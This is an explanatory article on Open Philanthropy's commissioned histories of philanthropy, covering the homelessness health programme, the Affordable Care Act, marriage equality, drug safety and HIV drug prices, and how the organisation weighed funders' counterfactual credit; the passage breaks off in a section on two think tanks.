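# Open Philanthropy's History of Philanthropy Case Studies and Their Use in AI Grantmaking

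## How Open Philanthropy came to commission histories of philanthropy

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a large American grantmaker. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. From 2013 on, it paid historians to work out how much foundations had contributed to events for which they often get the credit, such as a federal law on health care for homeless people or the fall in the price of HIV drugs. It wanted the answers to help it judge what kinds of grant might do a great deal of good. The case studies later played some part in its thinking about AI risk.

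Open Philanthropy began inside GiveWell, a nonprofit that evaluates charities and advises donors. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy, wrote in *GiveWell and Good Ventures* (2012) that GiveWell had met the donors Tuna and Moskovitz in 2011, when their foundation, Good Ventures, was new and planned to eventually give substantial sums. GiveWell was then looking beyond its usual charities under the name GiveWell Labs. In August 2014, GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project, which, according to GiveWell's chronology, became a separate entity in June 2017.

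GiveWell became known for asking for evidence, above all from trials that compare people who received some help with similar people who did not. This works well for malaria nets, but a campaign to change a law offers no such comparison, because Congress decides once whether to pass the act, with dozens of groups trying to influence the decision at the same time. A funder that wants a track record for that sort of work has to look for it in history.

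Open Philanthropy's approach to risk was a further reason to commission the histories. Under what it calls hits-based giving, a funder accepts that most of its grants may fail, because a few very large successes could outweigh all the failures. A trial of a typical programme is little help to such a funder, which needs to know whether the very large successes happened and whether foundation money had much to do with them. By 2018 the organisation was granting more than $100 million a year, and *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) introduced Karnofsky as searching for philanthropy's "transformative successes".

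### One book of success stories

The search began with existing books on philanthropy. In *Philanthropy's Success Stories*, Karnofsky (2012) reported that most were how-to guides and that most of the histories did not list cases in which foundations had, or failed to have, an impact. He found one exception, the casebook to Joel Fleishman's *The Foundation: A Great American Secret*, which describes 100 foundation initiatives since 1900, chosen as among the highest-achieving. Karnofsky went through the whole volume and sorted the cases in a spreadsheet. He warned that his notes were loose impressions and that he knew about most of the cases only from the casebook.

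Some of it impressed him a good deal. He thought foundations could reasonably claim credit for schools and hospitals in the rural South, the research behind the Green Revolution in farming, the Pap smear, the first combination drug therapy for AIDS, and advocacy that led to federal laws on nuclear weapons and on health care for the homeless. He was surprised by how often foundations had tried to change what colleges and graduate schools teach, and how often the universities had gone along.

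Of the 100 cases, 78 dated from after 1950, but nine of the 14 that Karnofsky rated highest dated from before 1950, and another from 1952. He thought this was perhaps because doing good has become a more crowded field. American governments spent 0.26% of GDP on health in 1902 and 7.06% in 2009. When the Commonwealth Fund tried out a rural hospital programme in 1927, government was doing almost nothing in that area, and few such areas remain.

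He also noticed that he admired the funders' choices of problem and organisation much more than their tactics. Hardly any success seemed to depend on an intricate or clever strategy, and he came to suspect that the choice of sector is "the most important choice a funder makes". The evidence for this is weak, as he partly conceded. A book that covers 100 cases briefly may leave out the strategy. Without failed grants from the same sectors to compare with the successful ones, nobody can tell whether the sector made the difference.

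The missing failures were his main complaint. He wanted to know how many had accompanied each success, and which of the successes people other than the casebook's admiring authors would also accept. His other objections concerned the handling of credit:

- The authors often made a thin case for a foundation's larger effect, or none. Their chapter on the Annie E. Casey Foundation's published data on the well-being of children was his example.
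- They implied that the Rockefeller Foundation's studies of population had slowed population growth, which has many other and, to his mind, stronger explanations.
- They favoured large foundations. One chapter headline named only the Edna McConnell Clark Foundation, though the text credited three others with funding the project earlier.
- They praised novelty where they could have reported results, even for programmes that Karnofsky believed had decent evidence behind them.

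He did not hold the authors responsible for all this, since foundations publish so little of substance on whether their work succeeds.

### What Soskis found in the literature

In 2013 GiveWell decided to see whether it could commission better histories of philanthropy. In the post that launched the project, it compared the work to checking the record of earlier net distributions before recommending another. It suggested a list of the 20 most important philanthropic successes of the past 25 years, a list of 20 expensive failures (which was not among the finished work), and case studies of around 10,000 words. Each study would examine what part philanthropists had played in a change, what else had caused it, who had opposed it and what good it had done. GiveWell gave a very rough figure of up to $250,000 for that year, and considered this more a research expense than giving. A staff member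 had already talked to about 15 people, including the political scientist Steven Teles and the historian Stanley Katz. They broadly agreed that little work of this kind existed.

One of the 15 was Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy with a doctorate from Columbia University and a fellowship at George Mason University. GiveWell hired him to survey what historians had already written. For *GiveWell Project Review* (Soskis, 2013), he used the notes and bibliographies of a handful of standard works to compile a list of hundreds of possible sources, then consulted dozens of the most promising. He examined most of these only briefly, to see how the author dealt with impact, and concentrated on the period after the 1960s at GiveWell's request. His conclusions therefore rest on his knowledge of the field and on sources he selected by judgement, a method he called impressionistic.

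He distinguished three senses in which people say a grant had impact. In the "mechanistic" sense, a grant had impact if the programme met its immediate aim. In the "humanitarian" sense, impact is the good the programme ultimately did, minus any harm. The "reproductive" sense applies when a foundation hopes that government will take over a programme, and impact then depends on whether the handover succeeded. Success in one sense doesn't guarantee success in another. A foundation might open clinics as planned and persuade Congress to fund them permanently without anyone learning whether the patients became healthier.

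Only a handful of the works dealt fully with impact. Soskis was struck by "how unaggressively many historians of philanthropy engaged with that question". They described at length how a foundation's staff designed a pilot programme, but passed quickly over how it moved from the foundation to a government agency, and they tended to stop once it was law. They rarely asked whether the same result might have come about anyway. GiveWell cared most about a funder's counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the funder.

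The exceptions were mostly books on a single programme, several of them about the early twentieth century, such as John Ettling's *The Germ of Laziness*, on the Rockefeller Sanitary Commission. Soskis thought that causes were easier to trace in that period because there were only a few big foundations, their archives were open, and in fields like public health they had more money and expertise than the government. Karnofsky had also noticed the tilt towards older cases and attributed it to better opportunities. Soskis's account suggests that the tilt may partly reflect which achievements are easier for historians to prove, since a foundation that worked alongside many others may have done as much as one that acted nearly alone.

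### The commissioned studies

Soskis then wrote short reviews of the literature on four claimed successes, followed by full case studies. GiveWell also took on Tamara Mann Tweel, another Columbia PhD, who had specialised in the history and ethics of philanthropy, health care and aging. GiveWell's summary of the early work also lists Bentley Allan, who compiled a bibliography on how climate change became an issue for governments. Suzanne Kahn and Paul Rubinson wrote studies later. The subjects lean heavily towards legislation and public policy. Karnofsky had singled out this part of philanthropy's record in a November 2013 post, *The Track Record of Policy-Oriented Philanthropy*, which described a broader effort to understand how philanthropy can influence policy.

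Open Philanthropy's *Historic philanthropic efforts to change policy* (2013), the notes of a meeting in May 2013, describes one familiar account of health care reform as a story "that we could then vet". Open Philanthropy's *History of Philanthropy*, a later statement of the brief, says that the organisation was commissioning studies of past successes and giving preference to "cases that seem — at first glance — to be strong examples" of donors changing society in a big way. The historians' task was therefore to test reputations, and a case with no reputation for success had little chance of being chosen.

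Coefficient Giving's *History of Philanthropy* lists nine commissioned case studies, one staff report and three pieces of work from the Urban Institute, a think tank in Washington. The list doesn't include dates. Most dates in the table are those of short posts in which staff announced the results. GiveWell's *The first case study from our history of philanthropy project* (2014) introduced the homelessness study, and the source list in GiveWell's *Urban Institute — History of Philanthropy Case Studies (October 2024)* (2024) dates the post on the Affordable Care Act. The other posts share the title *History of Philanthropy Case Study*: Hassenfeld (2015) on drug safety, Karnofsky (2016) on the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, Karnofsky (2016) on the Center for Global Development, Karnofsky (2018) on HIV drugs and Muehlhauser (2018) on state tax credits.

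| Author | Subject | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Benjamin Soskis | Health Care for the Homeless programme | 25 March 2014 |
| Tamara Mann Tweel | Pew Charitable Trusts and drug safety legislation | 15 May 2015 |
| Benjamin Soskis | Passage of the Affordable Care Act | 2 September 2015 |
| Suzanne Kahn | Founding of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities | 20 May 2016 |
| Benjamin Soskis | Founding of the Center for Global Development | 15 June 2016 |
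| Luke Muehlhauser (staff) | Early growth of several fields | April 2017, updated August 2017 |
| Tamara Mann Tweel | Clinton Health Access Initiative and HIV drug prices | 10 January 2018 |
| Suzanne Kahn | Center on Budget and Policy Priorities and state tax credits | 2 February 2018 |
| Benjamin Soskis | Marriage equality | Undated in the list |
| Paul Rubinson | Nuclear nonproliferation and threat reduction | Undated in the list |
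| Paul Rubinson (Urban Institute) | Pugwash conferences on science and world affairs | Undated; after the December 2017 grant |
| Maoz Brown (Urban Institute) | US student movements | Undated; after the December 2017 grant |
| David Austin Walsh (Urban Institute) | Conservative philanthropy in higher education (literature review) | Undated; after the December 2017 grant |

The HIV drugs study is dated 2018, but Tweel (2016) had already set out its findings in *The Clinton Foundation and the Declining Price of Antiretroviral Drugs*, published in September 2016 on HistPhil, a blog on the history of philanthropy that Soskis co-edits. Open Philanthropy also supported Soskis's work on the blog, as the editors disclosed at the top of Tweel's post. It paid for this work as part of his consulting, so the support never appeared in its grants database. The Hewlett Foundation's *Urban Institute* page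 also records $150,000 in June 2021 for the programme Soskis led there, which included HistPhil. A small group of people wrote the studies, ran one of the few outlets that would discuss them and received money from the same funder. The disclosures are open enough, but this overlap means that criticism from outside the group counts for more.

The Urban Institute grant, made in December 2017, was by far the largest in the project. Luke Muehlhauser and Alexander Berger investigated it for Open Philanthropy, which hoped that the institute would eventually produce useful case studies with little help. The institute planned six to eight studies and literature reviews, three of which appear on Open Philanthropy's own list. Open Philanthropy's description of the grant gives the amount as $265,833, but its list of grants, as of 2025, gives $365,833. The $100,000 difference suggests a top-up, though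 its date is less clear. The description mentions a change to the amount in October 2022, which might be the top-up, with the old figure left in the text. But Good Ventures' *Urban Institute — History of Philanthropy Project* still gave $265,833 in April 2025, so it is more likely that the 2022 change produced the lower figure and that the extra $100,000 came later.

With the higher figure, the five history grants that Good Ventures lists add up to $462,833. The other four include $50,000 for an update of *Millions Saved*, a project of the Center for Global Development, and $25,000 for a workshop of historians at the Rockefeller Archive Center. The total excludes Soskis's consulting fees. The project was cheap for an organisation of this size. According to GiveWell, it committed another $180,000 to the Urban Institute between October 2024 and June 2026 for at least seven more studies, on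 global health.

### How a study was made and checked

The first study is the best documented. It concerns a programme in which the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation and the Pew Memorial Trust spent $25 million on health care for homeless people in 19 cities. Congress then set up a national programme on the same model in the McKinney Act of 1987. The casebook lists the foundations' programme among its 100 successes. For *History of Health Care for the Homeless*, Soskis (2014) interviewed twelve people, including the foundation officials who had run the programme, leading advocates for the homeless and the congressional staff who had drafted the law. He also read the existing literature and traced the bill through its successive versions in congressional records.

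The case study's main weakness was its reliance on memory, since the events had taken place nearly three decades earlier and the witnesses sometimes disagreed. Soskis settled what he could by checking written sources or discarding a recollection that no other witness shared, but he said that parts of the timeline remained uncertain. He could trace the handover to government, but he could do little to answer the humanitarian question, because researchers at the time had thought it not worthwhile to try to measure the programme's net effect on patients' health.

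Ben Rachbach, a research analyst at GiveWell, then checked the study, and GiveWell published a summary of his review. He broke Soskis's thesis into two arguments. The first was that advocates and the political climate were the main reasons the homelessness bill came about, and that the foundations played only a marginal part. The second was that the foundations were the main reason the bill included health care. Rachbach picked ten factual claims that he considered among the most important to these arguments and checked the original sources for eight; the other two relied on books that were hard to get. For each of the eight, he asked whether the source supported the footnote, whether Soskis had quoted it accurately and in context, and whether the footnote was enough to support the claim in the text.

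All eight sources supported their footnotes. The footnotes also supported Soskis's claims, with two exceptions. In both, he had credited the foundations with a definite effect on the word of Jim Wright, a sociologist whom the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation had hired to collect data on the programme. Rachbach did not think the word of one person paid by the foundation was enough evidence for such definite claims.

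His larger doubt was whether Congress might have put health care into the bill even if the foundations had never run their programme. He pressed Soskis, who went back to some of his witnesses and reported that none of his sources, written or oral, had mentioned any other candidate for a federal model. The foundations are therefore the most likely source of the design, but this does not show that legislators would have left health care out if they had lacked a model to copy. Rachbach thought this was "inherently really hard to be sure about" and suggested finding out what the people involved in the bill believed.

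Most commissioned research is checked for accuracy less thoroughly than this, but the review has limits. Rachbach took the good result on eight claims as a sign that the rest were probably sound, but an author is likely to document his central claims best, and Rachbach's spreadsheet listed other claims that their footnotes did not fully support. A check of footnotes also can't reveal which witnesses Soskis should have interviewed but didn't. Soskis's study is the only one in the organisation's list with a review beside it.

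The exercise changed GiveWell's view of the case. GiveWell said it had chosen the programme partly because people kept citing it as one of philanthropy's clearest successes. It also said the casebook's short account had made the foundations' effect look relatively larger than Soskis did.

### Lessons and the early field growth report

According to Open Philanthropy, the cases as a group made it more ambitious and more willing to work on daunting problems for a long time. It was also surprised by how many funders had led the creation of a new nonprofit instead of backing somebody else's plan. This relates to a recurring distinction in the studies between active funders, who choose a goal and then seek or create grantees for it, and passive funders, who choose among proposals that others bring to them. Many funders do some of each. Muehlhauser noted that in the case of the state tax credits,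 funders mostly followed the think tank's lead until the Rockefeller Foundation commissioned an evaluation that pushed the think tank to rethink its work in the states.

The remaining lesson was that a funder can prepare for political change by helping a young field of research or advocacy grow, even when no political opportunity is in sight. This kind of funding, called field-building, pays for people, centres, journals and conferences to enlarge the field as a whole rather than to produce any one result.

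None of the studies published by the end of 2016 was about the growth of a whole field. Luke Muehlhauser, a member of Open Philanthropy's staff, took up that subject himself. Until 2015 he had been executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small nonprofit in Berkeley that works on the dangers of advanced AI, so he had firsthand experience of trying to build a field that most academics ignore. Open Philanthropy published his "Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth" (the "early field growth report") in April 2017, and he updated it that August. The report differs from the historians' work in its choice of subjects as well as its authorship. It covers well-established fields such as bioethics, but also cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, which has never won scientific acceptance.

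## Campaigns for health laws and marriage equality

It is usually easy to tell whether a campaign for a law or court ruling succeeded, but much harder to say how much of the success was due to its funders, because by the end many groups have been pushing for the same thing for years. Soskis met this problem in his studies of health care for homeless people, the Affordable Care Act and same-sex marriage. The problem is mildest in the homelessness case, where two foundations paid for one programme and Congress then adopted a very similar one.

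### A pilot that became federal law

The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation and the Pew Memorial Trust called for proposals in December 1983. According to Soskis, they would accept only one application per city, from a coalition that included public and private agencies, had the mayor's support and promised to serve at least 1,500 people a year. Robert Wood Johnson paid for the programme in 14 cities and Pew in five. Philip Brickner, a New York doctor whose own hospital scheme was the model, directed it nationally. Its staff saw more than 200,000 homeless people over the four years of funding.

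The coalition rule changed how cities organised this kind of care. In 14 of the 19 cities, the coalition that ran the programme did not exist before the foundations' call. Drew Altman, who oversaw the programme at Robert Wood Johnson, told a congressional hearing that the groups would never have got beyond a first meeting without the prospect of substantial money. The foundations were mostly responsible for this local effect.

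A federal law was a more distant hope. Rebecca Rimel, who ran Pew's side, expected cities and states to take over the cost and thought of federal money as "aspirational". Brickner said he'd had no idea the programme would lead to legislation. But Altman did make some early contacts in Congress. He appointed Andy Schneider, who worked for Henry Waxman, to the programme's advisory committee. Waxman's House subcommittee would handle any bill on the subject. In March 1985 Altman also described the programme to another House subcommittee, though he did not ask Congress to adopt it.

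The pressure on Congress came from homelessness activists. A Washington group led by Mitch Snyder had used fasts and an occupation to draw attention to homelessness since the late 1970s. In 1986 his group and the National Coalition for the Homeless drafted a bill that 61 House members sponsored. Its health care section already resembled the foundations' programme, although the advocates had no formal connection with either foundation. They then decided to press only for the emergency measures and leave permanent housing for later. That winter Snyder and others camped on a heating grate outside the Capitol. Democrats had just won control of the Senate, the new Speaker of the House promised to move fast, and Reagan signed the McKinney Act in July 1987.

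The best evidence that the pilot shaped the law's health section comes from the people who drafted it, who worked in more than one congressional office. David Bley, the congressional aide who helped the advocates write the narrower bill, knew little about the pilot and asked Schneider whether it was a sensible model. Schneider later led the rewrite of the section in Waxman's subcommittee, and Waxman credited the foundations on the House floor.

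Soskis's earlier literature review for Open Philanthropy, the *RWJF-PEW HCHP Report*, repeated a claim that Congress copied the section almost verbatim from the foundations' call for proposals. When he compared the two texts, he found only a basic resemblance and came to suspect that the claim was "something of a philanthropic urban myth".

Rachbach's remaining doubt is whether Congress would have paid for homeless people's health care anyway. In May 1985, when the pilot was less than six months old, Waxman introduced a bill for a national study of the subject, and the bill became law that October. Soskis looked for evidence that the pilot had prompted Waxman and found none. Waxman, the member of Congress who mattered most for the health section, may therefore have taken up the issue on his own.

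However, Jim Wright, the sociologist who collected the programme's data, recalled that congressional staff had called him with questions for months in 1986. One had underestimated how many of the patients already had Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, and Wright's figure lowered the bill's expected cost. If he remembered correctly, the foundations made the health section easier to vote for as well as easier to write. But the story depends on his word, which Rachbach had thought insufficient to support definite claims.

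Soskis described the outcome as a convergence in which the advocates created the opportunity and the foundations had a working programme ready. Maria Foscarinis, who lobbied for the National Coalition, gave the foundations less credit, telling him that the programme "happened to be there and available for insertion" and that she would not compare it to what the activists had put in. Their views differ less than they seem to, because Foscarinis was explaining why there was a law at all, while Soskis was mostly explaining what it contained.

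The law extended the programme to 108 cities, and 208 projects were running by 2009, but the handover to government also meant that the foundations no longer controlled the design. Jim O'Connell, who has run the Boston project since it began, told Soskis that under later federal rules, funding covered care in clinics and on the street but not the same doctors' work in hospitals. This weakened the link between hospital and shelter that the pilot had tried to build. Foscarinis's larger regret was that presenting homelessness as an emergency may have lost the advocates a chance of more lasting reform.

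### The campaign for the Affordable Care Act

Soskis began *The Impact of Philanthropy on the Passage of the Affordable Care Act* as a study of one funder, Atlantic Philanthropies, which had backed Health Care for America Now (HCAN), a coalition of unions and progressive groups. He soon widened the study because many other funders had worked on health reform, some for decades. The Affordable Care Act, which they all wanted, passed in March 2010 and expanded insurance coverage through subsidies, new marketplaces for private insurance and a larger Medicaid.

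Atlantic gave $26.5 million of the roughly $47 million that HCAN raised. The coalition's member organisations gave about $9 million, George Soros $5 million, the California Endowment $4 million, and the Oak and HJW foundations $1 million each. Atlantic had no programme on health reform when it first considered the idea. Its president, Gara LaMarche, believed that a Democratic victory in 2008 would create a rare opportunity, and Atlantic made a planning grant in the summer of 2007, a year before HCAN's public launch. Atlantic paid up front instead of in instalments that depended on results, so the coalition could plan for the whole campaign.

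Few American foundations could copy this. Atlantic was based in Bermuda, so it was not subject to the rules that limit how much US foundations can direct to lobbying. It had also committed to spending its whole endowment by 2020, which made large bets easier.

HCAN spent more than $17 million on organising in 43 states and passed 90% of it to local groups that already knew their members of Congress. It spent just under $20 million on advertising. According to an evaluation that Atlantic commissioned, the advertising had a limited effect overall, which is unsurprising given that interest groups on all sides spent $200 million on television advertisements about health care in 2009 alone.

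Soskis found better evidence for some of HCAN's other work. HCAN supplied politicians with stories of people whom insurers had failed, and Democratic leaders used them in speeches. It also attacked the insurance industry while the White House still disliked that approach. Chris Jennings, who advised the White House on health reform, told Soskis that HCAN had helped push the administration towards the approach, but that the administration would have adopted it without HCAN.

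The largest claim for HCAN is that it kept the left united. Many progressives wanted the government to insure everyone, and in 1993–94 their refusal to accept less had helped defeat Bill Clinton's health plan. HCAN persuaded many of them to back the "public option", a government-run plan that would compete with private insurers. When it became clear the Senate would not accept the public option, HCAN persuaded them to support the bill without it.

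There are several problems with this. Jacob Hacker, a political scientist, had published a version of the public option in 2003. Others then persuaded the Democratic presidential candidates to adopt it, and some form of it was in their plans by early 2007, so it might have attracted progressives without HCAN. Some Senate staff thought the fervour for it made the bill harder to pass. Admirers gave HCAN credit both for promoting the policy and for giving it up. Both choices could have been right at the time, but it is hard to imagine a sympathetic observer counting anything HCAN might have done about the public option as a failure once the bill had passed.

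### Dividing the credit

HCAN joined the campaign near its end. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, the Kaiser Family Foundation and the Commonwealth Fund had also worked on health reform, and some funders had spent decades on the research and advocacy that HCAN drew on. In *An Update on Open Philanthropy's History of Philanthropy Project*, written for HistPhil, Soskis warned that writers tend to favour groups that help with the final push over those that prepared the way. He also described a paradox in which more important laws attract more groups, making it harder to show that any one of them made the difference.

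Philanthropy Roundtable's *$27 Million to Pass Obamacare* makes a bolder claim for Atlantic's influence. It notes that the act passed the Senate without a vote to spare and cites observers who thought it unlikely to have become law without Atlantic's money. But the same argument applies to other groups. If the bill needed 60 votes and got exactly 60, ten groups that each secured one of those votes could all correctly say that the bill would have failed without them, and each could claim credit for the whole law.

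Two groups may also each do enough to keep a wavering senator's support. The senator would then still vote yes if either group were absent, so neither makes a difference by itself, but the bill would fail if both were absent. The counterfactual impacts of all the funders therefore need not add up to 100%. This explains why people Soskis interviewed could be sure about the effect of philanthropy as a whole but vague about the effect of each part. Mike Miller of the advocacy group Community Catalyst said "You'll never get there" about the search for the one critical thing.

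A funder needs to know how much its money changed the odds of success, rather than how to divide the credit. If Atlantic's $26.5 million raised the odds of the law passing by one percentage point, that is equivalent to paying $2.65 billion for the law. If it raised them by ten points, the equivalent price is $265 million. Either might be a bargain for a law of this size, but the difference matters a great deal to a funder choosing between this and other causes, and Soskis's study contains no evidence that would distinguish the two cases.

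Soskis's sources are part of the reason. He interviewed 36 people, but few congressional staff would talk, and he could not independently verify some of what HCAN and the foundations said about their dealings with lawmakers. He relied most on books by two of HCAN's own directors. One of them, Marc Stier, conceded that paying local groups for each event or press report had tempted everybody to exaggerate. Soskis thought of a useful test but did not carry it out. Comparing the budgets of a few randomly chosen state groups before and after HCAN's money arrived would have shown how much extra campaigning the money bought, though not how many votes the campaigning changed.

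At a board meeting in July 2010, four months after the law passed, even Atlantic's founding donor, Chuck Feeney, questioned whether anyone could determine if Atlantic had had a real impact. The chairman answered that the White House had been saying HCAN's work made a huge difference. *Philanthropy and Organizing*, an insider's memoir from NCRP, suggests that the board might have become less willing to make grants of this kind if the bill had failed. The board was therefore likely to judge the strategy largely by whether the bill passed, which also depended on many other things.

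### The climate bill that failed

While Congress was working on health care, it was considering a cap-and-trade bill, which would have limited greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The campaign for the bill was also well funded. The House passed it in June 2009, but the Senate never voted on it.

Theda Skocpol, a political scientist at Harvard, compared the health reform and climate campaigns in *Naming the Problem*, a January 2013 report that Soskis quotes. She argued that health reformers had invested in coalitions and political organisation well beforehand and that the climate campaign had not. In January 2010, the Republican Scott Brown won a Senate seat in Massachusetts, giving his party the vote it needed to block legislation. HCAN and its allies kept pressing Democrats to pass health reform, while the climate effort "simply lost steam". Skocpol also stressed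 that HCAN worked in the districts of nearly all Democrats in Congress. In her view, funders too often assume that centralised campaigns that are good with the media have influence over Congress.

The comparison is useful because the two cases had much in common, including the president, the party majorities and the state of the economy. Unlike a study of the health law alone, it also includes a failure, which shows that a well-funded campaign and a Democratic Congress do not guarantee a law.

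Comparing the two campaigns cannot show that HCAN's organising made the difference, because they differed in many other ways. After their defeat in the 1990s, Democrats had largely agreed on the outline of a health plan. Massachusetts had passed a similar law with support from both parties in 2006. Several industry groups had decided that some reform suited them, and hospitals struck a deal with the White House and the Senate Finance Committee in July 2009. Philanthropy may have contributed to the agreement among Democrats, but the credit for that would go more to the older funders of research than to HCAN.

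The two bills were also at different stages when Brown won. Both chambers had already passed versions of health reform, so its supporters could look for a way to finish, but the climate bill still had to pass the Senate. The bills also competed for the time and political courage of the same senators, so they are not independent cases, and the success of one may have made the other less likely.

Skocpol's comparison is not independent support for Soskis, because he used her as one of his main authorities on HCAN. Scholars Strategy Network's *Philanthropy in a Time of Polarization* (2014) describes an article by Steven Teles, Heather Hurlburt and Mark Schmitt that examines the same two campaigns, so it adds no new cases. A better test of HCAN's approach would compare members of Congress from districts where it organised heavily with similar members from districts where it did not.

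### Marriage equality

The campaign for same-sex marriage took much longer. In 2001 the Evelyn and Walter Haas, Jr. Fund, a foundation in San Francisco, gave a $2.5 million challenge grant that helped the lawyer Evan Wolfson start Freedom to Marry, a national campaign. Wolfson recalled in an essay for the Haas Jr. Fund that many leaders of the gay rights movement had rolled their eyes at the idea. The grant did not attract other foundations as quickly as he had expected.

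More money came after 2004, when a group of foundations began to fund the campaign's state-by-state strategy together. They and their partners spent $153 million over the next 11 years, according to the Haas Jr. Fund's *Changing Hearts and Minds*. *Marriage Equality* (2017), a case study by Bridgespan, a consultancy for nonprofits, reports that the Haas Jr. Fund and the Gill Foundation brought 26 of the movement's leaders together in early 2005 to agree on a common strategy. The Haas Jr. Fund had thus become an active funder, after starting as a passive one that Wolfson had to persuade. The various funders' money supported lawsuits, public education and ballot measure campaigns.

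In June 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in *Obergefell v. Hodges* that same-sex couples have a constitutional right to marry. Bridgespan reports that public approval of same-sex marriage rose from 27% to more than 60% in less than two decades of focused effort. In *Philanthropy's Role in The Fight for Marriage Equality*, Soskis (2018) described the ruling as the end of a decades-long movement and a dramatic change in public attitudes. According to Coefficient Giving's summary, he concluded that the funders' support was significant but interacted with wider cultural and political shifts that made the change possible.

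The rise in approval does not help much to separate the effect of the campaigns from that of wider social change. The funders paid for campaigns to change people's minds, but over the same years more gay people were living openly, and more Americans had a gay friend or relative. The campaigns and the social change can also reinforce each other. A lawsuit puts couples on the news, which may encourage others to come out, and a more accepting public makes the next lawsuit easier to win. A national average would rise in much the same way whichever of the two had the larger effect. To tell them apart, a historian would need to know whether opinion moved faster in states where the funders spent heavily than in similar states where they did not.

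The ideas also came from outside philanthropy. Collins's *Legal entrepreneurship and the evolution of multidimensional advocacy in social movements* credits persistent advocates such as Wolfson, and specialised media that spread their arguments, with moving marriage to the top of the movement's legal agenda. The foundations then provided staff and money to promote those arguments.

If attitudes were changing anyway, the money may mainly have made the ruling come sooner. That could still be a very large effect, because every year of delay would have kept many couples from marrying. A later case might also have gone the other way, since the Court decided this one by five votes to four and its membership changed within a few years.

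### Drug safety and the price of HIV drugs

Tweel's study of the Pew Charitable Trusts makes the strongest claim for a single funder. It covers a 2012 law on the safety of the medicine supply chain. The passage that appears in GiveWell's *Pew and drug safety legislation* credits Pew with putting the issue on the legislative agenda in 2011, building the coalition that ensured the law's passage and keeping weak proposals from displacing strong ones. Pew had learned this kind of work over time. Rimel told Soskis that she had wanted the homelessness programme partly to show Pew's board what investment in policy advocacy could achieve. The claim is more believable than a similar one about the Affordable Care Act would be, because the subject was technical and Pew's own staff did much of the work. But companies, officials at the Food and Drug Administration and leading politicians helped Pew, and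 any of them might have taken up the issue later without it.

How much credit the Clinton Health Access Initiative seems to deserve for cheaper HIV drugs depends on the starting point. The Clinton Foundation's *Clinton Health Access Initiative* starts in 2002 with drugs that cost governments over $10,000 per person per year, which makes the initiative seem responsible for almost the whole fall to $140 by 2005. Tweel's *A Dollar A Day* found that most of the fall came before the initiative's contribution. Activists first pressed drug companies into selling to pilot projects for about $1,000. Indian manufacturers, which had grown by supplying Brazil, then created a market in generic drugs at about $350, which Tweel considered the most important and lasting cause. The initiative brought the price down to $140 by organising governments into a buying club and offering manufacturers large, predictable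 orders in return for thinner margins. The Advocate's *Clinton Foundation secures anti-HIV drug price cuts* (2003) reported that UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV, praised the deal as "building on previous price reductions". The drop from $350 to $140 was much smaller in dollars than the earlier ones, but it allowed a health ministry to treat five patients for what it had cost to treat two.

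### What Open Philanthropy concluded

GiveWell concluded from the homelessness study that the foundations had shaped one part of a law that others brought about. The study supports this conclusion well.

The post that announced the Affordable Care Act study (Griffes, 2015) went further, reporting that philanthropic spending as a whole had played a "critical, though not necessarily easily quantifiable" role. The study supports the claim that the role was hard to quantify better than the claim that it was critical. Much of the case for "critical" comes from people who ran, funded or worked with the campaigns. They may well be right, because it is hard to picture the bill surviving early 2010 with no organised support. But this is a judgement about all the spending together, so a funder can't use it to decide whether to make the next grant.

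Karnofsky (2018), in *The Campaign for Marriage Equality*, was more cautious and wrote that philanthropy "likely played a role" alongside broad cultural trends. That fits the evidence. Later accounts were somewhat less cautious. Open Philanthropy named a room in its San Francisco office after marriage equality, and Budiman (2024), in *Seven Philanthropic Wins*, listed it among achievements "made possible by philanthropic funders", though she also mentioned the cultural shift. She disclosed that Good Ventures had made a few small grants for that cause.

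Open Philanthropy wanted to learn from Pew's current work as well as its history. In July 2014 it gave Pew $3 million for work on criminal justice. Its *May 2017 Update on Grant to Pew Charitable Trusts* (2017) lists learning how philanthropy can change policy as a major goal of the grant, which Open Philanthropy did not renew. Open Philanthropy was therefore already funding Pew when it published Tweel's favourable study in May 2015. Coefficient Giving's summary still describes Pew's role in the drug safety law as central, which Tweel's account supports, and rightly does not call it indispensable.

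Karnofsky (2018) openly disagreed with part of Tweel's HIV study. In *Clinton Health Access Initiative's Role in Global Price Drops for Antiretroviral Drugs*, he was confident that the fall in prices was the sort of "hit" that Open Philanthropy looked for, but not that any particular funder or nonprofit had been crucial to it. He was less convinced than Tweel that the initiative had been crucial even to the last stage, though he guessed that it had at least sped things up. Tweel's own evidence supports his doubts. When the initiative started, capable manufacturers and a more permissive legal environment were already in place, large buyers were forming, and the World Health Organization was on its way to offering quality control. Karnofsky also thought it more likely than not that activists had been crucial to the drug companies' retreat in South Africa, but noted that the study had not focused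 on that phase.

From its case studies as a whole, Coefficient Giving now concludes that progress is rarely quick and that funders should be willing to persist for many years. The marriage equality case supports this, since 14 years passed between the Haas Jr. Fund's grant and the ruling. The other cases fit less well. The homelessness programme went from a call for proposals to a federal law in under four years, Atlantic's money for HCAN took less than three, and Pew's law passed the year after Pew got the issue onto the agenda. These funders moved quickly partly because others had already done the slower early work.

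## Two think tanks started with foundation money

Many funders may help to pass a law, but a new organisation usually starts with only one or two, so a historian can more easily find out who proposed it, who paid and on what terms. Open Philanthropy commissioned studies of two Washington think tanks it admired. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities analyses how government budgets and taxes affect people on low incomes, and the Center for Global Development (CGD) works on rich countries' policies that affect the world's poor.

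### The Field Foundation and Bob Greenstein

Three days after Ronald Reagan won the presidency in November 1980, John Kramer phoned Bob Greenstein, who ran the federal food programmes and was about to lose his job. Kramer was one of Greenstein's mentors and president of the board of the Field Foundation in New York. He offered Greenstein a grant to start a nonprofit that would defend the programmes. Greenstein was interested but said he could not raise money while in office, and Kramer promised to take care of the fundraising.

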